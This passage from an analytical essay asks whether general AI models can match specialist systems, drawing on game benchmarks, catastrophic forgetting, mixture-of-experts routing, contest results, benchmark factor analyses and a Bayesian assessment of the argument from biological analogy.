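Togelius is also a co-author of a sequel. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *GVGAI-LLM*, gave games from the same collection to language models. At each step the model received a map made of text characters and the rules in English, and chose one move. It had no simulator and no record of its earlier moves. The table gives the percentage of games won by three of the nine language models and by Olets, a search program that had won an international competition on these games. (The averages are simple means of the six results.)

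| Game | Olets | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-r3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 100 | 4 | 80 | 28 |
| Boulderdash | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape | 68 | 12 | 96 | 60 |
| RealSokoban | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 0 | 68 | 56 |
| Zelda | 76 | 0 | 76 | 64 |
| Average | 54 | 3 | 54 | 39 |

Gemini 3 Flash, a model that also writes essays and computer code, tied on average with a program designed for these games. It did much better than Gemini 2.0 Flash on four games and no worse on the other two, so Google's changes between the versions didn't trade one of these games against another. Gemini 3 Flash probably used more computation per move, though, which can hide a trade-off.

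The results are also very uneven. None of the nine language models won a game of Boulderdash, which combines large maps, fast enemies and boulders that can trap the player. Stronger models have come out since, so that result may be out of date. But Gemini 3 Flash usually won at four of the six games and almost never at the other two, so being good at several games didn't guarantee being passable at the rest.

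### How learning one task affects another

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. The gradient of its error on a task describes how the error changes as each parameter changes, and each adjustment moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients for tasks A and B, a small step of size $\eta$ (eta) that trains the network on B changes its error on A by about

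$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

The product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is positive when the two tasks require similar adjustments. Training on B then also reduces the error on A, which researchers call positive transfer. If the product is negative, the gradients conflict and training on B makes the network worse at A. If it is zero, training on B has no effect on A. In these terms, Hoel's claim that adapting a network to one job handicaps it at another means that every job has a negative product with some other job. That is probably true, but the other job may not be one that anyone cares about.

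An imaginary network with a single parameter $\theta$ (theta) shows how two tasks can conflict. The network always outputs $\theta$, but the correct output is 1 for task A and −1 for task B. The error is the squared distance from the correct output. If the network learns A perfectly and then learns B, $\theta$ ends at −1 and the error on A is 4. Training on both tasks at once gives $\theta = 0$, with an error of 1 on each.

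With a second parameter, $\varphi$ (phi), the output can be $\theta + \varphi$ on task A and $\theta - \varphi$ on task B. If both parameters start at zero, training on A brings each of them to ½. Training on B then moves them to $\theta = 0$ and $\varphi = 1$, which gives the right answer on both tasks. The network no longer forgets A, because it has enough capacity to treat the two tasks differently. Real tasks are rarely this easy to separate, but the example shows why a larger network can avoid a trade-off that a smaller one can't.

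Once a network has reached its lowest possible total error on the two tasks, their gradients cancel, so $g_A = -g_B$. Unless both gradients are zero, any further reduction in error on one task then increases error on the other. The network is at the equivalent of the edge of Levins's fitness set, and adding capacity moves that edge outwards.

Forgetting can be much more severe than this. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers. When they then taught it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It would have been better evidence for Hoel than the failure to transfer a skill, which he wrote about, because learning the new skill destroys the old one.

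DeepMind published a method in March 2017, a few months before Hoel's essay, that reduces how much a network forgets an old task when it learns a new one. The method estimates how much each parameter matters for the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. A single network trained this way learned ten Atari games in turn and kept much of its skill at the earlier ones, but did worse than ten separate networks would have.

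A simpler remedy is to mix the tasks together during training. Companies train language models on code, novels and scientific papers more or less at once, so the model never goes long enough without any of them to forget it. But forgetting often returns when a company fine-tunes a model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. In 2022 OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions and found that it had become worse at some tests of translation and reading comprehension. Mixing in some of the original training text greatly reduced these losses. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared ordinary fine-tuning for programming and mathematics with a method that allows only limited changes to the model. The limited method preserved more of the model's old abilities but usually taught it less. Fine-tuning therefore involves a real trade-off of the kind the sceptics describe,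 because the same training that improves a model at one task can make it worse at others.

Whether one model can do several tasks well sometimes depends more on how it is trained than on the tasks. *SEAgent* (2025) trained one model to operate several pieces of software. Training it on all of them at once worked less well than training a specialist for each. The researchers then trained specialists separately, taught a single model from examples of their successes, and trained that model further on all the software. This model outperformed the specialists' combined results, so the weaker first result didn't show that the tasks were incompatible.

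### When learning one task helps with others

Positive transfer would be hard to explain if adapting to one task mostly meant getting worse at others. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 commercial games, then adapted it to games it had never seen and compared it with models trained on those games from scratch. In the best case, its success rate was 52% higher in relative terms. A rise from 40% to about 61% would be a gain of that size.

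Transfer can also occur between less similar tasks. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that a fairly small model trained on simple arcade games such as Snake got better at mathematics problems that involve images. Its average gain over three tests was larger than that of a model trained on mathematics. It also kept its general visual abilities, which specialist models often fail to do, according to the paper. One plausible explanation is that both tasks involve tracking positions and planning several steps, and the games gave the model a lot of practice at both.

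*D2E* (2025) describes a different kind of game model, one that infers a player's key presses and mouse movements from a recording. A version trained on many games identified the right keys 63% of the time in a shooting game it had never seen, which was as good as or slightly better than a specialist model. That game resembled others in its training, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform on very different games.

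*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, warns against counting too much as transfer, since using one learning method for many games is different from using one trained network for them all. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used the same algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but needed a separate network for each. DeepMind's Gato (2022) used a single network to play Atari games, control a robot arm and caption pictures. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Its range was broad but its performance often mediocre, which is quite close to Kelly's picture of a mind that does many things passably.

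### Mixture-of-experts routing

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that today's most general models succeed through specialisation inside them. They cite mixture-of-experts models, in which parts of each layer are divided into many smaller networks called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a component called the router gives every expert a score and uses only the few with the highest scores. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for a token $x$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight that the router gives it, the combined output is

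$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where $k$ is the number of experts used. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. In most of its layers the router picks 8 of 256 experts.

The main purpose of this design is to reduce computation. A model can store a lot of knowledge in its parameters without using all of them for every word. Goldfeder and colleagues instead describe the design as an acknowledgment that tasks compete for space in a network. It may also reduce that competition, since tasks that use different experts are less likely to interfere with each other. But a company would have a good reason to use routing even if no two tasks ever conflicted.

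The experts are also often less specialised than their name suggests. When the French company Mistral AI examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found that the router sent papers on biology and philosophy to much the same experts. The router seemed to respond more to grammar and formatting, such as the indentation in computer code, than to subject. Another open model, OLMoE, showed clearer specialisation by subject, so the degree of specialisation varies between models. DeepSeek-V3 sends every token through one additional expert that all subjects share, as well as through the shared layers that relate words to each other. Its designers evidently thought that much of the model's knowledge is useful for every subject.

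Even if every expert handled one subject, this wouldn't show that specialists beat generalists, because the experts learn together and none of them can answer a question alone. A rat is a generalist even though its heart and liver are specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception allows for a general system with specialised parts, so their argument becomes advice about how to build one and no longer limits what one system can do.

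### Contests between specialist and general systems

Specialised AI systems seemed to have an advantage in mathematics. In July 2024 two of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and one solution took the systems three days. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 on the new problems, enough for gold, working in ordinary English and within the time limit for human contestants. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model.

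The two years had different problems, and Google had partly prepared Gemini for the event by giving it a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems. The general models had caught up with specialist systems, but the specialists had improved too and were still useful. In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle system also solved five of the six problems, with proofs that a computer could check.

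Competitive programming allows a closer comparison because OpenAI built both the specialized model and the general one. It trained o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming to make o1-ioi, named after the International Olympiad in Informatics. It also designed a procedure for o1-ioi that generated thousands of solutions to each part of a problem and chose which to submit. OpenAI then tested o3, a later general model, without any such procedure.

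| | o1 | o1-ioi, extra training only | o1-ioi, with the procedure | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site | 1673 | 1807 | 2214 | 2724 |
| Points at the 2024 olympiad (gold: about 360) | – | – | 213 | 396 |

Both sides can find support in the table. Specialisation helped o1-ioi outperform the general model it came from, but the next general model, o3, beat it easily within months. o3 had learned to do part of what the procedure did without being given it, for example by writing a slow but reliable program to check the answers of a faster one. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that an o3 specialised in programming would have done better still, and it might have. But the competition premise is about whether specialists displace generalists, and a specialist does little to displace them if the next general model soon overtakes it.

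Chess is a much better example for the sceptics. Stockfish, a free chess program, is rated around 3600. In August 2025 o3 won a chess tournament for general AI models, and Magnus Carlsen, commentating on the final, estimated its rating at about 1200, the level of a casual club player. These ratings are on different scales and newer models may play better, but a gap this large is unlikely to have closed. Stockfish is a small program built only for chess and examines millions of positions a second, while a general model has to use billions of parameters to produce a single word. A specialist has a large advantage when a task rewards repeating one simple calculation a vast number of times.

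Protein structure prediction is another example. Goldfeder and colleagues call AlphaFold the archetypal specialist, and scientists still predict protein shapes with it or a similar tool, not a chatbot. But AlphaFold has itself become more general, with mixed results. AlphaFold 3 (2024) extended the system from proteins to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and its makers reported that this single model beat specialised tools at predicting how proteins bind to drugs and to DNA. It didn't beat the best RNA system, which had help from human experts.

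### When a cheap specialist is good enough

Specialized models don't have to be better than general ones to stay in use, because they can be cheaper, and a company that only wants to sort its email doesn't need a general model's other abilities. In 2024 the company Predibase fine-tuned small language models separately for 31 tasks and reported that they beat GPT-4, a far larger general model, by an average of 10 points out of 100. Predibase sells fine-tuning, and GPT-4 was already a year old, but the result is believable.

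Suppose a general model costs $0.001 per message and a specialist costs a hundredth of that, but building the specialist costs $50,000. A company that sorts 10 million messages a month would save $9,900 a month with the specialist and recover the $50,000 in about five months. A company that sorts 10,000 messages a month would need more than 400 years. Specialists would therefore probably take over a few very common tasks, while general models handle the many rare ones. Specialists and generalists coexist in roughly the same way in nature, and this pattern supports only a weak form of the competition premise.

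Hoel's example of generalists losing out was narrow neural networks beating people. Among AI systems, however, generalists later displaced specialists on many tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, language models trained simply to predict the next word took over many language tasks that specialised models had dominated.

### Do abilities rise together?

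Contests compare only a few systems, but benchmarks (standard tests for AI) can also show whether models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was only a little higher for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68).

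Several researchers have looked for a single factor behind these correlations, like *g* in people. If each pair of $K$ benchmarks has correlation $r$, the first factor accounts for a share of the variation equal to

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If every pair of five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.875, the first principal component explains 90% of the variance in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found the same share for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI found about half using a more varied set of benchmarks. In people, the figure is usually 40 to 60%.

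These percentages depend heavily on the method and the sample. Krakauer used principal component analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that this method treats all variation in scores, including measurement error, as shared between benchmarks. It can therefore make a common factor look stronger than it is. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, researchers disagree over whether there are one, two or three factors mostly because the models they test vary and their sets of benchmarks are narrow.

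Krakauer also found that the first factor's share of the variation fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models such as o1 arrived in September 2024. As Krakauer acknowledges, this drop is weak evidence that newer models are becoming more specialised, because the second figure comes from only four models on four benchmarks. With so few models, the first factor would account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

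Most of the correlation may reflect improvement over time. A model from 2025 is better than one from 2020 at nearly everything, because it is usually larger, has more training data and benefits from better methods. This makes it harder for a psychologist to tell whether the correlation reflects a common mental ability, but it is important evidence against the trade-off premise, because developers have been able to improve many abilities at once. However, as in van Noordwijk and de Jong's model, growing budgets could be hiding trade-offs among AI systems of the same size.

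### What Epoch's index can show

Epoch AI combines results from 59 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To calculate it, Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark has a level of difficulty. The greater a model's capability relative to a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score, which follows an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

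The evidence for a common factor is how well the index predicts a model's individual scores, and Epoch AI reports that it predicts them very well. A rising index doesn't prove that such a factor exists, because the method produces one number per model whatever the data look like. The index also mostly leaves out the specialised systems that matter for this argument, such as Stockfish, which couldn't take most of the tests. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks and warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

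After the main factor, Epoch AI found a weaker one that it jokingly calls "Claudiness", being good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), also by Epoch AI, confirmed the pattern with separate indexes for the two subjects. The gap in mathematics may be closing, though, since the mathematics scores of two recent versions, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were within one point of their general scores. If being good at programming made a model worse at mathematics, one would expect the gap to persist or grow.

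The essay on Claudiness offers two explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability helps with every task. In a "contingent" world, abilities are unrelated, and models improve at everything only because companies pay for separate work on each one. The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the amount companies spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

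The dot product of two tasks' gradients, $g_A \cdot g_B$, is usually positive in Epoch AI's deep world and usually close to zero in its contingent world. Hoel's principle requires it to be usually negative for tasks that matter, which isn't the case in either world. Progress in the contingent world could be very expensive and would slow down if the money ran out, but paying to make a model better at chemistry wouldn't make it worse at law.

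General models can still have large gaps in ability that an average score hides. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced a test based on Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game, to see whether AI systems improve at a hard task by attempting it. The systems tested struggled to improve. This fits the earlier observation that language models do better on competence than on learning. A model that can't learn from experience will be weakest on tasks it wasn't trained for.

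### Copies, adapters and tools

Software can get around trade-offs in several ways that organisms can't. The simplest is copying. When a population of bacteria loses the ability to live on ribose, its descendants usually lack it too. But a company that fine-tunes a copy of a model for law, and finds that the copy has become worse at poetry, still has the original and can use each for what it does best. The trade-off still exists within the fine-tuned model, but it needn't affect the company's customers.

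Software can also change configuration between tasks. One kind of fine-tuning leaves the original model unchanged and stores the changes in a small add-on called an adapter. Predibase ran 25 adapted versions of one model on a single processor, applying the adapter each request needed. A polar bear, by contrast, can't take off its fur in a hot climate. Kaura predicted something similar to adapters in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, arguing that an artificial mind could turn parts of itself on and off, so many trade-offs would be only temporary. Kaura also thought that choosing the right configuration would be difficult to implement. This choice still causes errors, since a system that picks the wrong adapter may do worse than one that has none.

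Finally, a general model can use a specialist as a tool. A language model that is bad at chess can run the chess program Stockfish and play its moves, and it will then play about as well as Stockfish. It has to recognise that the problem calls for a chess program and describe the position correctly, but neither requires being good at chess. Some animals also rely on specialists, as cows rely on microbes in their stomachs to digest grass. But a cow can't acquire new microbes for every kind of food, while a language model can use any program that someone connects to it.

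This is a problem for the competition premise, because improving a specialist also improves any generalist that can call it. Hoel could object that a language model and Stockfish are two systems, and that he denied only that "one brain, or one neural network" could do everything. But someone who asks an AI service to analyse a chess game gets the same analysis whether it comes from one network or two. Goldfeder and colleagues would probably welcome the combination, since they recommend building strong specialists and connecting them where necessary.

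Tools help a general model only when a suitable specialist program exists. There was one for chess, but a new board game won't have one yet. The model might be able to write one, since programming is among its strongest skills. Otherwise it has to learn to play the game itself.

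## How much the absence of a universal organism should change a belief

The absence of a universal organism might still be evidence about what machines can do, even though researchers can now test AI systems directly. Hoel claims little more than this when he introduces the comparison in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*, where he calls it "an argument by analogy". The numbered version of the argument is meant as a proof, so it fails if any premise it relies on is false. As evidence, the argument could still count for something if a premise were weak, because even a loose comparison can make a conclusion slightly more likely. But its defenders would then need to say how much more likely, and none of them does.

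### How philosophers judge analogies

Someone who argues by analogy notes that two things are alike in some ways and concludes that a further feature of one belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. John Stuart Mill was not persuaded, because people knew so little about the conditions there that might matter for life.

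Counting similarities isn't enough, because some are irrelevant. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do.

The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore proposed a causal test in 1966. In the familiar case, the shared features must help cause the feature one wants to infer, and there must be no strong reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the new case. The two cases also mustn't differ in anything essential to that cause. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a fluid. They later discovered that the amount of heat, unlike the amount of a fluid, can change as it flows, which made the analogy unacceptable by Hesse's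 standard.

Her test is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal objects attract electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

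Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) relaxes the test. Bartha requires a clear connection in the familiar case, which can be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof, and no known difference that would break this connection in the new case. Suppose someone knows that a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and guesses that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. The proof for rectangles uses the fact that two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. A box with sides $a$, $b$ and $c$ has faces of area $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$. The sum of these areas is fixed, and their product is the square of the volume. Three numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal, so the connection carries over and the guess is correct.

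*Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that Bartha's criteria still depend on ambiguous words such as "causal" and "critical". John Norton doubts that any general criteria will work. He thinks each good analogy depends on a local fact, as Bartha (2020) explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy*. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that the moon has mountains. He could conclude this because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. These philosophers disagree about rules, but all their accounts require asking what connects the known features to the known result, and whether that connection holds in the new case.

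### The mapping premise as an analogy

The mapping premise compares species with minds. Both have limited resources and usually do best at what selection or training has adapted them for. The conclusion that no mind is general is an inference from the known result that no species is universal.

Most of the reasons there is no universal organism come from how natural selection works, so they don't apply to machines. For example, no population has to cope with every environment, but a company can train one model on law, chemistry and computer code. The analogy therefore fails Hesse's test for these causes.

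Finite resources are different, because they limit machines as well as animals. If they helped prevent a universal organism, they should also help prevent a machine that matches every specialist at its own task. But this part of the analogy adds little, since the example of the two buttons already proves that no agent can be best at every problem.

Most people are more interested in whether machines could outdo humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The biological equivalent would be a species that outdoes one other species at nearly everything the other does to survive, and such species exist. People brought grey squirrels to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century, and the greys have since replaced red squirrels in most of England and Wales, helped by a virus they carry that kills red squirrels. Red squirrels now survive mainly in conifer forests and on islands. Grey squirrels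 replaced red squirrels without being universal organisms, since ducks, for example, do far better on ponds.

### A calculation with made-up numbers

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that people can build machines that outdo humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and let $E$ be the observation that evolution has produced no universal organism. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of $H$ after one takes $E$ into account:

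$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose someone initially gives $H$ a probability of 50%, and $E$ is certain if $H$ is false. If $E$ is 99% likely when $H$ is true, learning $E$ lowers the probability of $H$ to $0.99/1.99$, or about 49.7%. If $E$ is only 50% likely when $H$ is true, learning $E$ lowers it to $0.5/1.5$, or about 33%.

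The new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of $E$ if $H$ is true divided by the probability of $E$ if $H$ is false. The table shows the ratio's effect on three starting beliefs.

| Starting belief in $H$ | Ratio of 0.99 | Ratio of 0.5 | Ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 49.7% | 33.3% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 47.4% |

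All these numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of them. But it is possible to say what someone would have to believe to choose one ratio over another. If $H$ is true, evolution would have produced a universal organism only if one were possible and evolution had also found it. Let $p$ be the chance that one is possible, given $H$, and let $q$ be the chance that evolution would have found it by now, given that it is possible. Then

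$$P(E \mid H) = 1 - pq$$

If $p$ and $q$ are each 10%, the value is 99%. A low $p$ is reasonable for anyone who thinks that machines' success at cognitive tasks is little evidence about whether one body could both survive at a deep-sea vent and hunt like an orca. A low $q$ is reasonable because selection never favoured the whole combination of abilities.

For 50%, $p$ and $q$ must multiply to a half, so neither can be below 50%, and if they are equal each is about 71%. A high $p$ requires that much the same limit applies to bodies and minds, so that if it doesn't stop machines it probably doesn't stop organisms either. This is the mapping premise again, so the missing organism can't also be the evidence for it. A high $q$ requires that evolution usually finds what is possible. A defender could point to the size of the search, since *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom,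 2012) cites a very rough estimate that $10^{30}$ to $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth. But even a large search is unlikely to find something that selection doesn't favour, so a figure near 99% is much easier to defend than 50%.

The argument gets weaker as its defenders become more certain about biology. Suppose someone thinks a universal organism is impossible for reasons unrelated to minds, such as the chemistry of proteins in hot and cold water. Then $p$ is zero and $E$ is certain whether or not $H$ is true, so learning that there is no universal organism shouldn't change this person's belief about machines.

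Assuming that $E$ is certain when $H$ is false favors the argument. If a universal organism had some chance of existing even if such machines were impossible, the likelihood ratio would be closer to 1 and the belief would fall less.

People have also always known that no animal is best at everything. Someone who starts at 50% may have already taken this into account, in which case lowering the belief would count it twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of old evidence. One way around it is to imagine what an engineer who had never heard of animals would believe about machines, and then ask how much a first biology lesson should change that belief. Another is to use analogies only to choose a starting probability when a hypothesis is new.

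### Engineering, economics and ecology

A defender could reply that the missing organism isn't the only evidence, because the same pattern appears in several fields. Hoel says his No Free Lunch principle applies across evolution, learning and engineering. An amphibious car is usually a poor car and a poor boat. In the pin factory Adam Smith described in 1776, ten workers who divided the job made about 48,000 pins a day, although each working alone might not have made twenty. Textbooks on reasoning generally say that several analogies support a conclusion better than one does.

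Evidence from three fields should change a belief more than evidence from one only to the extent that the three are independent. Suppose the evidence from each field has a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply to 0.512, which lowers a belief of 50% to about 34%. If all three only repeat the same fact, the combined ratio is still 0.8, and the belief falls only to about 44%.

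These cases overlap a great deal, because each involves dividing limited time, energy or material among several uses. Anyone who knows that resources are limited would expect specialists in all three fields. Resources are limited whether or not people can build machines that outdo humans, so the pattern is hardly less likely if $H$ is true.

Specialisation in economics is weaker support for the argument than it looks, because producers can gain from specialising even when one of them is better at everything. In 1817 David Ricardo imagined that England needs the work of 100 people for a year to make some cloth and 120 to make some wine, while Portugal needs only 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal is better at both, yet it gains by making only wine and trading some of it for English cloth, because it then gets the cloth with the labour of 80 people instead of 90. So a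 market full of specialists isn't evidence that no producer could outdo the others at every task.

Engineering has examples on both sides. Phones have largely replaced pocket cameras, alarm clocks and street maps, although a professional's camera still takes better pictures. An ordinary computer does the work of a typewriter, a calculator and a filing cabinet. People who argue from analogy tend to pick examples that suit them, so someone who mentions the amphibious car should also mention the phone.

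Some independent evidence remains, because ecologists and AI researchers have separately measured losses that come with adaptation. Some bacteria that adapted to heat became less fit in the cold, and some language models forgot old skills during fine-tuning. These losses have different physical causes, so the findings don't just repeat each other. But researchers in both fields have also found gains without losses, and a defender of the argument who counts the losses has to count those gains too.

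### Evolution as evidence that engineers will succeed

People also use evolution to argue the opposite. Hans Moravec reasoned that because blind evolution produced intelligence, engineers should be able to do the same before long. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

Shulman and Bostrom break this argument into steps. Evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it can't have been extremely hard for evolution. That means it isn't extremely hard for engineers either, so they will probably succeed before too long.

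Shulman and Bostrom find a problem with inferring that intelligence can't have been extremely hard to evolve because evolution produced it on Earth. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. Anyone who wonders about this must live on one of those planets, and will find that evolution produced intelligence there. They would find the same thing if intelligence appeared on nearly every planet with life. The observation is certain in either case, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it doesn't help decide between them. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

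Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether ten or a thousand people exist, each alone in a room. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who exists, so someone in one of the rooms should still consider the two group sizes equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence also favours hypotheses on which more people exist, which makes the larger group 100 times as likely as the smaller one.

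Applying the self-indication assumption to planets restores Moravec's inference, because there would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it isn't. They acknowledge that many people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

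With the self-sampling assumption alone, we need evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee we would see. Observers would exist even if intelligence had evolved only once, so cases where some of it evolved separately are informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since separately evolved complex learning, memory and tool use. These cases count against the idea that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal.

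But these cases aren't completely independent. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. That ancestor may also have had an obscure and extremely unlikely feature that later made intelligence possible. In slides published by MIRI, Shulman lists this as one possibility. The others are that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, or that the hard part is getting from a crow or chimpanzee to a human.

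The timing of evolution is also evidence about how many unlikely steps intelligence required. Suppose it required $n$ steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Of the planets that complete all $n$ steps in time, a proportion of about $f^n$ would finish within the first fraction $f$ of the habitable period. The Earth has used roughly four-fifths of its habitable period. With seven such steps, about 21% of successful planets would have finished this early, since $0.8^7$ is 0.21. With fifty, about one in 70,000 would have. Our history may therefore contain a few extremely unlikely steps, but probably not dozens.

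The selection effect concerns how hard intelligence is to produce, not whether it is possible. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence is possible in a physical system that weighs about 1.4 kilograms. The absence of a universal organism is weaker evidence about what is possible, because a lack of examples proves very little. But Moravec's argument isn't direct evidence that machines can outdo people, since evolution hasn't produced an intelligence that does so either.

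It also has to pass the same causal test as Hoel's analogy. Evolution succeeded through trial and error on an enormous number of animals, which engineers can't repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the evolution of nervous systems within a year could take as many as $10^{44}$ operations per second, compared with $10^{16}$ for the fastest supercomputer when they wrote. Cleverer methods would need far fewer operations, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say how many. Confidence that engineers will find a shorter route therefore has to be based on what engineers have achieved rather than on evolution.

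A similar selection effect weakens the argument from the missing organism. Suppose a universal organism had appeared two billion years ago and outcompeted every other species in that species' own environment. It would have displaced our ancestors too, unless we descended from it. Observers who aren't universal organisms would therefore nearly always find that no such organism had taken over their planet, even if such organisms had taken over many others. This raises the probability of $E$ when $H$ is true, so the missing organism should lower anyone's belief in $H$ even less.

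Deery (2020), in *Intelligence in humans, non-human animals, and machines*, draws a pessimistic conclusion from evolution without mentioning trade-offs. Deery argues that the need to survive shapes the intelligence of every natural species, and that engineers have no suitable equivalent for machines. The causal test applies here too. The need to survive also shaped birds' wings, but aircraft fly without it, so Deery needs a reason to think that intelligence differs from flight. The conclusion also covers only intelligence like that of evolved species, and a machine could outdo people at most tasks without that kind of intelligence.

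### The argument from new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue from biology that computers can't have true general intelligence. Their argument relies on affordances, a concept the psychologist James Gibson introduced in the 1960s. An affordance is something the environment offers an agent, whether helpful or harmful. For example, a step lets a person climb, and a locked door keeps them out.

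The main example is an engine block. Its makers designed it to power a car, but people could also use it as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts.

1. A general intelligence has to be able to find new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use can't be deduced from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't reveal that it can crack coconuts.
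3. An algorithm can work only with the objects and properties that its design defines, explicitly or implicitly.
4. So an algorithm can't find a truly new use, and no algorithm can be a general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues admit that a planning program could work out how to crack the coconut if somebody told it that engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things and that coconuts are breakable, but they argue that the program wouldn't then have discovered anything. A robot could learn that the engine block is hard by bumping into it. They argue that it still wouldn't know that hardness matters for cracking the coconut and that moving the block to the left doesn't.

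Roli and colleagues think organisms can do better than algorithms because they have their own goals. A living thing constantly builds and repairs itself, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), lists organisms' ability to make themselves and set their own goals as one of three fundamental differences between living things and algorithms. Roli and colleagues add that nothing matters to an algorithm, so it can't tell which of an object's countless properties are relevant. They believe even bacteria can find new opportunities, though in a much more limited way.

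A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects to the claim that a program's inputs entirely determine its outputs, whereas an organism's actions also come from its own history. The commenter says "history" seems to be just another word for memory, and that language models have plenty of it in their parameters and in the text of the current conversation. That is a good answer to the claim as worded, but it doesn't answer the claim about goals, since a language model doesn't have to keep itself alive.

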